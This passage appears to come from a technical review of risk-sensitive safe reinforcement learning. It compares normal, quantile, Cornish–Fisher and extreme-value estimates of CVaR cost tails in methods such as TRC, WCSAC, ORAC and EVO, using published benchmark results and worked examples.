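Unlike the TRC papers, this study counts a violation when an episode's total cost exceeds the limit. Such a count could test the normal assumption directly. If a policy is exactly at its limit under the formula with $\alpha=0.25$, 10% of episodes would exceed the limit under a normal distribution, but up to 38% could under other distributions with the same mean and variance. But Kim and colleagues report the total over all of training, which combines the final policy's violations with those of all the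 unsafe policies before it. A count for the final policy alone, using the same discounted cost as the constraint, would measure the error in the normal prediction.

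## Measured cost tails of trained agents

The TRC experiments don't include the average cost of the worst episodes, which is the measurement that would test the normal formula. Several groups have measured it for other agents. The trust-region agents among these limit only the mean cost, so the results are evidence about the formula and the estimated moments, but not about TRC's surrogates.

### A normal and a quantile critic side by side

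The cleanest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained WCSAC with two kinds of safety critic. The normal critic predicts the mean and variance of the cost return and computes the CVaR with the formula for a normal distribution. The quantile critic takes a level $u$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the $u$-quantile of the cost return. Its training loss weights underestimates by $u$ and overestimates by $1-u$, which pushes each prediction towards the right quantile. The CVaR is estimated by averaging the predictions over random levels between $1-\alpha$ and 1, without assuming a shape for the cost distribution.

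In SpyGame, the limit on a spy's total cost was 25 in the version with nearly normal costs and 15 in the bimodal version. Yang and colleagues trained both critics five times at each of several $\alpha$ values and ran the final policies for 10,000 episodes. Even at $\alpha=0.1$, the tail contains 1,000 episodes, so sampling error is small.

When costs were nearly normal, both critics kept the CVaR below the limit at every $\alpha$. When costs were bimodal, the quantile critic still did, but the normal critic did only for $\alpha$ between about 0.7 and 1. Below 0.7, the CVaR with the normal critic exceeded the limit, and the excess grew as $\alpha$ fell.

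Shape error would produce a different pattern. For the spy in the earlier calculation, who runs the same small risk on every mission and has a 6% chance of early retirement, the normal formula is about 10% too high at $\alpha=0.5$. It is too low only above about $\alpha=0.85$, by at most 1% or 2%. A normal critic with exact moments would therefore have been too cautious in the range where the trained one was unsafe.

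An underestimated variance fits the bimodal results better. The formula multiplies the standard deviation by $k$, which rises from 0.50 at $\alpha=0.7$ to 1.755 at $\alpha=0.1$, so the same error has a larger effect at small $\alpha$. But this explanation fits the nearly normal version less well. In that version, the cost of a spy at the limit has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and an agent that ignored it would end up about 1.3 above the limit at $\alpha=0.1$. The trained agents instead ended up below the limit, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ fell, and the normal critic produced the more cautious agent. Either the normal critic's variance was not too small in that version, or some other error outweighed the shortfall.

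### The overshoot is already in the mean

Yang and colleagues also compared the critics on two Safety Gym tasks: reaching a goal with the point robot (PointGoal) and pressing the right button with the car (CarButton). The limit was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and the results cover 100 episodes for each of ten seeds:

| Critic and training α | PointGoal: return | PointGoal: mean cost | PointGoal: CVaR at 0.5 | CarButton: return | CarButton: mean cost | CarButton: CVaR at 0.5 |
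|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, α = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Normal, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, agents trained with the normal critic exceed the limit by 53% on PointGoal and by 152% on CarButton, while those trained with the quantile critic stay within it. Yang and colleagues note that the measured costs are not normally distributed and cite this to justify the quantile critic.

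The normal assumption can't explain much of the gap. At $\alpha=0.5$, the normal formula multiplies the standard deviation by 0.798, and the largest possible multiplier for any distribution is 1. For nonnegative costs, the true CVaR is therefore at most $2/1.798=1.11$ times the formula's value. If the formula puts a policy at the limit of 25, its true CVaR is at most 27.8.

Even this 11% allowance is too large, because the mean costs alone exceed the limit. The normal formula adds a nonnegative amount to the mean, so with correct moments it would have given at least 37.23 for the PointGoal policy, whatever the shape of the distribution.

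When agents are trained at $\alpha=1$, where only the mean counts, the normal critic still fails on both tasks. The quantile critic's mean cost is lower by 17.0 on PointGoal and 41.0 on CarButton, compared with 16.4 and 42.6 at $\alpha=0.5$. Nearly all of the quantile critic's advantage is therefore present even when the constraint does not include the tail.

The remaining explanations are errors in the estimated mean or a problem in the optimization. Yang and colleagues observed that the Lagrange multipliers of both normal-critic agents soon settled at small values although the policies were unsafe. They conclude that the critic's estimate had fallen below the limit, so the agent stopped optimizing for lower costs. Both kinds of agent share the conversion to a discounted limit, the averaging over the replay buffer and the rule for updating the multiplier, so none of these alone can explain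 the difference between them. The two kinds differ in the network and its loss.

Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting. Another possibility is that the quantile critic overestimates costs, which would make the agent more careful. The critic's Huber loss squares errors smaller than 1 instead of taking their absolute value, and Yang and colleagues mention that this can bias the learned distribution. The bias is upward when most costs are zero. If 10% of outcomes have a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, every error lies in the squared range, and the learned quantiles average 0.18 instead of 0.1. The low returns are consistent with overestimation, since the quantile agent at $\alpha=0.5$ had a return of 0.64 on CarButton, compared with 21.36 for an agent with no constraint. They would also be consistent with accurate estimates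 on a task where acting safely greatly reduces the return.

### Tails that look too thin

The CVaR figures in this comparison are somewhat suspect. The normal-critic agent at $\alpha=0.5$ has a mean cost of 37.23 on PointGoal, and the worse half of its episodes averages 38.29, so the better half must average 36.17. These two averages are remarkably close for a task in which hazards change position every episode.

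Results on StaticEnv, a simpler task with one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a random starting position, give a second reason for doubt. In their original evaluation of WCSAC, Yang and colleagues trained an unconstrained agent on this task, and it took the shortest path. Its mean cost was 21.7 and its CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ was 42.8, so nearly all of the cost fell in half of the episodes, presumably those in which the hazard lay in the way. In the later evaluation, an unconstrained agent on a task with the same name had a mean cost of 18.53 and a CVaR of only 19.11. The slight change in reward between the two versions hardly explains why the spread almost vanished.

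Averaging each seed's episodes before ranking would produce such narrow spreads, although Yang and colleagues describe ranking individual episodes. If something like this happened, the true tails are worse than reported. The argument about the normal critic is unaffected because it uses only the means. The quantile critic's success is less certain. Its mean cost on PointGoal is 20.80, so a CVaR more than 1.2 times the mean would exceed the limit. On a modified version of this task with shorter episodes, another group measured CVaRs between 1.6 and 1.9 times the mean.

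### A normal critic that met its limit

The original StaticEnv results also contain a case in which the normal critic worked at a small tail fraction. The limit was 15, and Yang and colleagues evaluated each method in 300 episodes from three seeds:

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mean | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| Normal critic, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
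| Normal critic, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| Normal critic, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

The agent trained at $\alpha=0.1$ has a CVaR of 14.3, just inside the limit. Its CVaR is about ten times its mean cost, the highest ratio possible at this tail fraction, so nine episodes in ten have almost no cost, and a normal distribution describes such costs very badly.

The formula can still be right for them. If every costly episode costs the same, the formula's error crosses zero when 3.7% of episodes, or 11 out of 300, are costly. Yang and colleagues don't report how many episodes were costly, so the close agreement with the limit may be luck. The critic's errors in estimating the moments may also have contributed.

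Random variation between training runs is also large. A constraint at $\alpha=0.9$ is almost a constraint on the mean, because $k$ is only 0.195. Yet the agent trained with it had a mean cost of 4.2, compared with 14.3 for the agent trained with a limit on the mean. Three seeds per method are too few to safely attribute this difference to the tail constraint.

### Quantile critics miss the limit too

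If the normal assumption were the main problem, replacing it should solve the problem. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* provides a test, because its version of WCSAC uses only quantile critics. The tasks are PointGoal1 and PointButton1 from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with episodes of 400 steps and a limit of 10. An agent trained at $\alpha=0.5$ should therefore have a CVaR of at most 10:

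| Agent, trained at α = 0.5 | PointGoal1: mean | PointGoal1: CVaR at 0.5 | PointButton1: mean | PointButton1: CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, average of quantiles | 8.0 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| WCSAC, linearized CVaR | 5.1 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| ORAC, linearized CVaR | 4.9 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

WCSAC with an ordinary quantile critic exceeds the limit by 43% on PointGoal1 and by 158% on PointButton1. Its mean cost on PointGoal1 is within the limit, so it fails to control the tail there, even though the critic does not assume a normal distribution.

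The linearized version uses a closely related quantile critic but computes the CVaR differently. It starts from the minimization formula for CVaR and holds the auxiliary variable $\nu$ fixed while the policy trains, so the quantity to control is an ordinary expectation. An outer loop searches for a good $\nu$. This change lowered the CVaR by 37% on PointGoal1 and by half on PointButton1, which the paper attributes to easier optimization. The comparison used five seeds for each of the two WCSAC variants.

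ORAC, the method the paper introduces, adds an exploration policy that favours actions with uncertain but possibly high reward and low cost. At $\alpha=0.5$, it met the limit on both tasks. At $\alpha=0.25$, its CVaR was at the limit on PointGoal1 (10.0) and above it on PointButton1 (12.7). Linearized WCSAC exceeded the limit on both tasks at $\alpha=0.25$, with CVaRs of 10.6 and 11.4 respectively.

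In a small maze in the same paper, WCSAC fails for reasons unrelated to underestimating the tail. A short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a longer path always costs 4. The CVaR limit is 5 at $\alpha=0.05$. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 3.8 and a true CVaR of 20. The normal formula would give 14.9, which is a quarter too low but still almost three times the limit, so the short path is ruled out under either value. WCSAC with a quantile critic found the long path in only 30% of its training runs, and otherwise got stuck without taking either path. The paper attributes this to an overestimate of the long path's cost and too little exploration. ORAC found the long path in 80% of runs.

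Training a quantile critic can also go wrong by itself. Keswani and colleagues train their reward critics with an optimizer that adds random noise. When they also used this optimizer for the quantile cost critic, the CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated its constraint.

### How expensive the worst tenth is

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail for five standard methods that limit mean cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes without random actions, using a new layout each time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. The budget was 25. The last column of the table below is a lower bound on the value the Gaussian formula would give with exact moments. By the earlier inequality $\sigma\ge(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mu)/R$, that value is at least $\mu+0.585\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mu)$ at $\alpha=0.1$.

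| Method | Task | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR divided by budget | Lowest possible value of the normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 88 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 100 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 89 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 157 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 241 |
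| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 287 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 180 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 239 |

The worst tenth of episodes costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. CPO's policies stay within the budget on average, but the other eight rows have mean costs above it. For CPO, the Gaussian formula would give a tail cost of at least 89, more than three times the budget. With exact moments, the formula would put every row of the table over budget, so the error from assuming a Gaussian shape is too small to make tails like these appear to be within budget.

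The gap between mean and tail is widest on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. OQ-SAC, a variant of ORAC that Tetteh and Fleming built, has a reported mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 on this task. When costs are nonnegative, the CVaR at this tail fraction can't exceed 10 times the mean, so the reported ratio of 10.2 must come from rounding the mean. Practically all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes. The normal formula could overestimate or underestimate the CVaR of such a policy, depending on how many episodes account for the cost.

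Costs on the locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots must not exceed a speed limit, can have a different shape. Tetteh and Fleming ran one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, for 200 episodes and found separate clusters of low and high cost, with 85 episodes above 250. On PointButton1 the costs were spread more diffusely, and only six episodes exceeded 250. The high-cost cluster on HalfCheetah holds more than 40% of the episodes. When costs take only two values, the formula overstates the CVaR if more than 24.5% of episodes have the higher value. If every episode in the low-cost cluster had zero cost and every episode in the other had the same cost, the formula would overstate the CVaR by about 29%.

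Some tasks have mild tails. In a building-energy simulation from the ORAC paper, the cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from a target over a month. WCSAC's worst 5% of episodes had an average cost of 699.7, only 12% above its overall mean of 623.3. When costs build up gradually over 720 steps, as they do here, the tail adds so little to the mean that the normal formula can make only a small error.

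### Hazards, and tails that no method controlled

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, training one OQ-SAC policy for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail generally worsens as hazards are added, but with a single seed per setting the trend is only suggestive. The policy trained with two hazards stays within budget more often than any other, yet its CVaR is almost three times that of the policy trained with one hazard. Its ten worst episodes cost 1,162 in total, and at most four of them were within the budget of 25, so the six unsafe episodes must have averaged between 177 and 194. If the remaining episodes cost nothing, the normal formula would understate this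 CVaR by about 20%, but would still give a value more than three times the budget.

Stronger constraints did not control the cost tail on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of method, including one that adds the unspent budget to the state and another that uses a quantile critic. A third adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the CVaR of the ten most recent training episodes, which is either measured directly, as the cost of the worst episode, or calculated with the normal formula. In all four families, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, while the CVaR stayed above about 130. Each configuration was run with only one seed, and Tetteh and Fleming don't rank the normal formula against the measured tail. Still, dropping the normal assumption was not enough to make a policy safe here.

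These data suggest that a tail can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common, as they usually are on the locomotion tasks. On PointButton1, some of OQ-SAC's safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of its episodes were safe. No method succeeded outside the locomotion tasks, so other differences between running and navigating could also explain the results.

### The normal critic on running robots

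For the locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming trained their own version of WCSAC with a normal critic at $\alpha=0.1$. The budget was again 25:

| Task | WCSAC: return | WCSAC: CVaR at 0.1 | WCSAC: penalty weight | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR at 0.1 | OQ-SAC: penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 5 | 2,868 | 0 | 25 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 5 | 2,656 | 0.9 | 20 |
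| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | 5 | 1,617 | 10.7 | 20 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | 5 | 877 | 1.0 | 30 |

WCSAC was safe with every seed on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Walker2d or Hopper. The result on Ant, a four-legged robot, is not much of a success, because an agent with a return of −683 has hardly learned to walk and so has little opportunity to exceed the speed limit.

The failures on Walker2d and Hopper are weak evidence about the normal formula. Unlike in the original WCSAC, the Lagrange multiplier stays fixed at 5, so the agent maximizes reward minus five times the estimated CVaR, and the budget of 25 does not affect training. If the penalty is too weak, the same violations could occur even with a perfectly accurate CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming set OQ-SAC's penalty weights separately for each task, at four to six times this value.

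An ablation of OQ-SAC also suggests that the penalty's weight accounts for the low CVaR. On Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with a penalty on mean cost and kept the weight at 30. The agent was then trained without any measure of the tail, but its CVaR was only 0.5, and its return rose to 1,246. In a test with one seed, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both reached a CVaR of 0 on Hopper when trained with a mean-cost limit of 5 instead of 25. These results support the earlier suspicion that TRC's low violation rates may come more from strictness than from its treatment of the tail.

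Most of these figures come from three seeds, with ten tail episodes for each trained policy. Even for exponentially distributed costs, a CVaR estimated from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 13%. Rare catastrophic episodes are a bigger problem because, if they make up 1% of all episodes, a set of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time.

### An independent reproduction

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, give results for another reproduction of WCSAC with a normal critic, which they checked against the published equations and code. They used an artificial cost that charges a small amount for large actions and adds a jump of 5 or 10 whenever the robot's sensor readings, taken together, exceed a threshold. The figures are average costs per step, from five seeds:

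| Task | Limit | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Button1 | 0.65 | 1.256 | 1.384 |
| Push1 | 0.65 | 0.608 | 1.078 |
| Hopper | 0.0159 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Ant | 3.4 | 3.906 | 4.443 |

Each policy ran for only 20 episodes, so the CVaR here is the cost of the worst episode. On Goal1, the agent was safe but had a return of about zero. On Hopper, it earned a high return with a tail cost right at the limit. On Button1 and Ant, even the mean cost exceeded the limit, as it did in the Safety Gym comparison.

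Even on Push1, which looks like the exception, at least one of the five policies broke the limit on its mean cost. The average over seeds is 0.608, which is inside the limit, but the standard deviation is 0.628, and five nonnegative numbers can't vary that much unless at least one of them is above 1.1. The tail is 66% above the limit. Shape error could produce a gap of that size between mean and tail, since at $\alpha=0.05$ the true CVaR can be twice the formula's value.

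Hou and colleagues caution that their runs can't separate the effect of the normal critic from the effects of reusing old data or keeping settings tuned for other tasks. Across the seven methods they tested, 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in the tail. These are the policies where a tail estimate could have made a difference. Testing the normal formula on them would require only the mean and standard deviation of each policy's episode costs, measured over far more than 20 episodes.

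## Replacing the normal assumption within a trust-region method

TRC uses its CVaR formula both to check whether the current policy is safe and to predict the CVaR of nearby policies without running them. Most alternatives to the normal formula can do the check, but few can make the prediction, which a trust-region method needs to choose its step.

### A larger multiplier

The smallest change is to replace $k$ with $R=\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, the largest multiplier that any distribution can require. If the moments are exact, the constraint $\mu+R\sigma\le d$ then keeps the CVaR within the limit for any cost distribution. The critics, surrogates and solver stay the same. For the worst tenth of episodes, $R=3$, which is also the normal factor at $\alpha\approx0.0035$, so running TRC with that setting gives a distribution-free bound on their mean cost without new code.

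Replacing the normal assumption makes the constraint more conservative. The multiplier rises from 1.755 to 3 at $\alpha=0.1$, and from 2.665 to 9.95 at $\alpha=0.01$. In the example with a limit of 2.5 at $\alpha=0.125$, every step has a small independent chance of a cost of 1. The normal formula permits a chance of 1.22% per step, which gives a true CVaR of about 2.7. The larger multiplier permits 0.81%, which gives a true CVaR of just over 2.

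Some of this caution is avoidable. Because costs are never negative, a policy with $\mu\le\alpha d$ is also safe, whatever its variance. The method can therefore accept a policy that meets either condition without losing safety, which helps most when costs are rare. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak helps much less. For example, a cost may sit at its minimum in 85% of episodes and be spread evenly over a range above it in the rest. This distribution has one peak, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is still 2.81 standard deviations above the mean.

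Squaring $R\sigma\le d-\mu$ gives the tail condition already used in Canary, the extension of CPO that limits the probability of exceeding a threshold. Canary therefore also limits the CVaR at the same $\alpha$, if its moments are right.

Putting $R$ into an otherwise unchanged TRC is riskier, because it also magnifies the error in TRC's second-moment surrogate. In the risky-action example at $p=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the correct slope of $\mu+3\sigma$ is 205 per unit of $p$. TRC's surrogates give −7, so the optimizer would rate a more dangerous policy as slightly safer. With the normal factor, TRC's slope was too small but had the right sign. Anyone who raises the multiplier should also adopt Canary's surrogate, which corrects the slope by adding past costs to the state.

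### Two methods that bound a mean and a variance

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, applied similar reasoning to reward. Their method, APO, maximizes $J-\eta V$ in KL-limited steps, where $J$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the return and $\eta$ is a chosen weight. They attribute the underlying probability bound to Selberg's inequality, but it is Cantelli's, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality:

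$$\Pr(X<J-t)\le\frac{V}{V+t^2},\qquad\text{so with } t=\eta V:\quad \Pr(X<J-\eta V)\le\frac{1}{1+\eta^2V}.$$

Because APO penalizes the variance instead of the standard deviation, its guarantee depends on the scale of the returns. With $\eta=3$ and a variance of 1, at most 10% of returns fall below the bound. With a variance of 0.01, this limit rises to 92%, so the guarantee is very weak for the most consistent policies. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a positive minimum variance over all policies, which is unnecessary with the multiplier $R$.

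Unlike TRC's surrogate, APO's bound on the new variance includes the change in the value function. In practice, Zhao and colleagues got better results by treating that term as a fixed hyperparameter and averaging over states instead of taking the maximum, as the theory does. The proof that each update improves the bound therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they ran. Late in training, that algorithm still had the highest average worst reward on 27 of 62 Atari games and 9 of 12 robot tasks, while PPO, a widely used method without a variance term, led on 20 and 1. In a test on one Atari game, very small and very large values of $\eta$ both did worse than moderate ones.

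Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turned the idea into a safety constraint that keeps the mean plus $\eta$ times the variance of an episode's largest single-step cost below a limit. To express this maximum as a sum, they add the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and replace each step's cost with $\max(c_t-M_t,0)$. These increments add up to the episode's largest cost, so the usual trust-region tools apply. A robot that spends 500 steps in a hazard has the same largest cost as one that touches it once, so the method does not replace a limit on the cost return, though adding a running quantity to the state is more widely useful.

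### Corrections for skewness and kurtosis

A less cautious option is to estimate the shape. The Cornish–Fisher expansion starts from the quantiles of a normal distribution and adjusts them for skewness and kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from extreme outcomes. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes out the version common in practice. Averaging its quantiles over the tail gives

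$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\mu+k\sigma\left[1+\frac{q}{6}\varsigma+\frac{q^2-1}{24}\kappa-\frac{2q^2-1}{36}\varsigma^2\right],$$

where $\varsigma$ is the skewness, $\kappa$ is the kurtosis minus 3 (its value for a normal distribution), and $q=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. The first two terms in the brackets are the earlier skewness correction.

The table below gives the estimates at $\alpha=0.1$ for several of the costs examined earlier. The column for the larger multiplier shows $\mu/\alpha$ where that is lower.

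| Cost | True CVaR | Normal formula | Larger multiplier, capped | Cornish–Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a cost of 1 at each step | 2.46 | 2.24 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.30 | 2.76 | 4.00 | 3.34 |
| Nine easy layouts to one hard | 14.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 100 | 62.7 | 100 | 76.1 |
| 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 18.5 | 10 | −7.9 |
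| Pareto, index 3 | 3.23 | 3.02 | 4.10 | undefined |

The correction works very well for moderately skewed costs with a single cluster. It removes only part of the error for two clusters, and it fails completely for rare large costs, giving a negative CVaR for a cost that can't be negative. The last term in the brackets causes this failure. At a fixed kurtosis, the estimate starts to fall once the skewness passes 1.7 for $\alpha=0.1$, or 0.7 for $\alpha=0.01$. An optimizer could therefore satisfy the constraint by making costs more skewed, which the correction is meant to prevent.

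The extra moments are also hard to learn. Writing the cost return as $c+\gamma C'$ again, the recursion for the third moment $U_C$ is

$$U_C(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[c^3+3\gamma c^2V_C(s')+3\gamma^2c\,S_C(s')+\gamma^3U_C(s')\right],$$

and the fourth moment adds another level. Each new critic inherits the errors of those before it. A surrogate that holds $V_C$ and $S_C$ fixed would repeat TRC's first-order mistake, although adding past costs to the state fixes this for every moment. Small batches don't help either. Five episodes can't have a sample skewness above 1.5, however skewed the policy's costs really are.

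### Mixtures of normal distributions

A mixture suits the navigation tasks, where easy and hard layouts form separate clusters. Let component $i$ have weight $w_i$, mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If $\nu$ is the quantile at which the mixture's tail begins and $z_i=(\nu-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\sum_iw_i\left[\mu_i\bigl(1-\Phi(z_i)\bigr)+\sigma_i\varphi(z_i)\right].$$

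Only $\nu$ lacks a closed form, so it has to be found by a numerical search, which *DiffCVaR* avoids by treating each component separately. TRC computes only one CVaR per policy update, so the search would add almost no computation.

The component-wise shortcut can be slightly off if every component uses the same tail fraction. Suppose half of all episodes cost 40 and the costs of the rest are normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 11.4. Each half has a CVaR of 40 at $\alpha=0.1$, but the mixture's CVaR is 40.9, because the worst 10% of all episodes includes the normal costs above 40 as well as some of the 40s.

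Fitting the mixture is harder. In *Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning*, Shahriari, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) use a sample-based loss to train a critic that predicts a normal mixture from stored experience. Unlike an older kind of critic that sorts returns into bins, it doesn't need to know the range of possible returns in advance. Averaging its predictions over starting states gives another normal mixture, from which the current policy's CVaR could be computed. But the weights and means of the components are not expectations of summed costs, so CPO's surrogate can't predict how they change with the policy. The mixture also can't represent a cluster of catastrophic episodes unless the data contain such episodes.

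### Modelling only the tail

Extreme value theory avoids describing the whole distribution. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which a random variable exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(C-u\le x\mid C>u)\approx1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape $\xi$ is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails with an upper limit.

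Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a trust-region method on this approximation. EVO, as they call it, records cumulative costs, keeps those above a threshold and fits $\xi$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood. It then calculates how far a chosen high quantile lies above the threshold. If $n$ is the number of samples, $N$ is the number above the threshold and $r$ is the extra probability to cover, that distance is

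$$e=\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(1-\frac{rn}{N}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

The threshold is the mean cost, so the constraint in each update is

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]+e\le d,$$

with states from the old policy and actions from the new one.

This limits a quantile rather than a CVaR. For an exponential cost with mean 1, the limit that covers 90% of episodes is $1+1.30=2.30$, while the average cost of the worst 10% is 3.30. The mean is also an odd choice of threshold for a theory about extremes, since 37% of exponential costs exceed it.

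A more serious weakness is that the tail term doesn't change with the policy within an update. Gao and colleagues calculate $e$ from recorded costs and treat it as a constant, so the gradient of the constraint is CPO's gradient of the mean. If the limit is 25 and $e$ is 8, the update is a CPO update with a limit of 17. A step that makes the tail much heavier at the same mean still satisfies the constraint. The heavier tail will raise $e$ at the next fit, but this only lowers the limit on the mean. The appendix gives the solver's starting violation as $J_C(\pi_k)-d$, without $e$. Code that followed this literally would omit the tail from the step.

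EVO also adjusts the tail level during training. It raises $r$ when the mean cost is above $d$ and lowers it, down to zero, when the mean is below $d$. A policy that satisfies the constraint has a mean below $d$, so $r$ and the safety margin keep shrinking. With enough training, the constraint reverts to CPO's.

Gao and colleagues prove that a suitable $r$ guarantees "zero violation", but only in the sense that the expected cost stays within the limit. The margin has to cover CPO's worst-case penalty, which can reach $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$ at their settings ($\gamma=0.99$ and a KL limit of 0.01). If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.02, the penalty can reach 28, which exceeds their cost limit of 25.

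### How well the fitted tail performed

Gao and colleagues collected costs during training on eight tasks and compared how well a generalized Pareto distribution and a normal distribution fit them. They measured fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. The generalized Pareto fit was generally closer, although they concede that it can be poor when extreme costs are not much higher than ordinary ones.

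This is reasonable evidence against normality, but weak evidence about CVaR. Training data mix many policies, so the pooled costs could look non-normal even if each policy's costs were normal. The statistic is also insensitive to the size of rare costs. Changing the cost of 1% of episodes from 10 to 1,000 moves the cumulative probabilities by at most 0.01 but adds about 99 to the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$.

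EVO's safety results look good. Gao and colleagues ran six seeds on each task and scored each method by dividing its average return by the sum of its share of violating episodes and a small constant. EVO came first on seven of the eight tasks, ahead of CPO, WCSAC and two methods that add the remaining safety budget to the state. CPO took eleven and a half hours and EVO took about half an hour longer, with the tail fits accounting for less than ten seconds of the difference. But they did not run CPO with a lower limit, which is the natural comparison because EVO works by lowering CPO's limit. A version with a constant quantile constraint also stayed safe but had a lower return, as expected if EVO's advantage comes from relaxing the margin once the mean is safe.

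The most surprising result is that EVO met its limit with so few samples for the fit. It did so with only 10 on one task, and once there were more than 20 on another. With 20 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.22 for exponential costs, which is too large to estimate the tail accurately. If the average excess is estimated correctly, lowering or raising $\xi$ by one standard error changes the estimated CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ from 5.6 to 4.5 or 7.5. EVO could tolerate this error because its adjustment of $r$ depends on the mean.

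Gao and colleagues enlarge the sample with costs from older policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This preserves the mean but distorts the distribution. If the new policy is twice as likely to take an action that led to a cost of 50, the correct adjustment counts that 50 twice. The published formula instead records a cost of 100, which may be impossible.

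They also prove that the fitted quantile has lower variance than one from quantile regression. The proof assumes that both methods use the same number of samples, although the tail fit uses only those above the threshold. For exponential costs and the 90% quantile, correcting this lowers the variance reduction from the claimed 70% to 19%. Even the 19% figure assumes that the threshold's quantile level is known exactly.

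### A fitted tail that does respond to the policy

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, repair two of these weaknesses outside the trust-region setting. They optimize the CVaR itself, and their tail parameters change with the policy. If a share $p_u$ of losses exceeds the threshold, the fitted tail gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=u+\frac{x+\beta}{1-\xi},\qquad x=\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

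They calculate $\xi$ and $\beta$ from the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses, and differentiate the result through the neural network while holding the threshold fixed. An earlier method by Davar and colleagues had to perturb every policy parameter separately, which is impractical for a large network. They choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, and use the sampled CVaR if no threshold passes.

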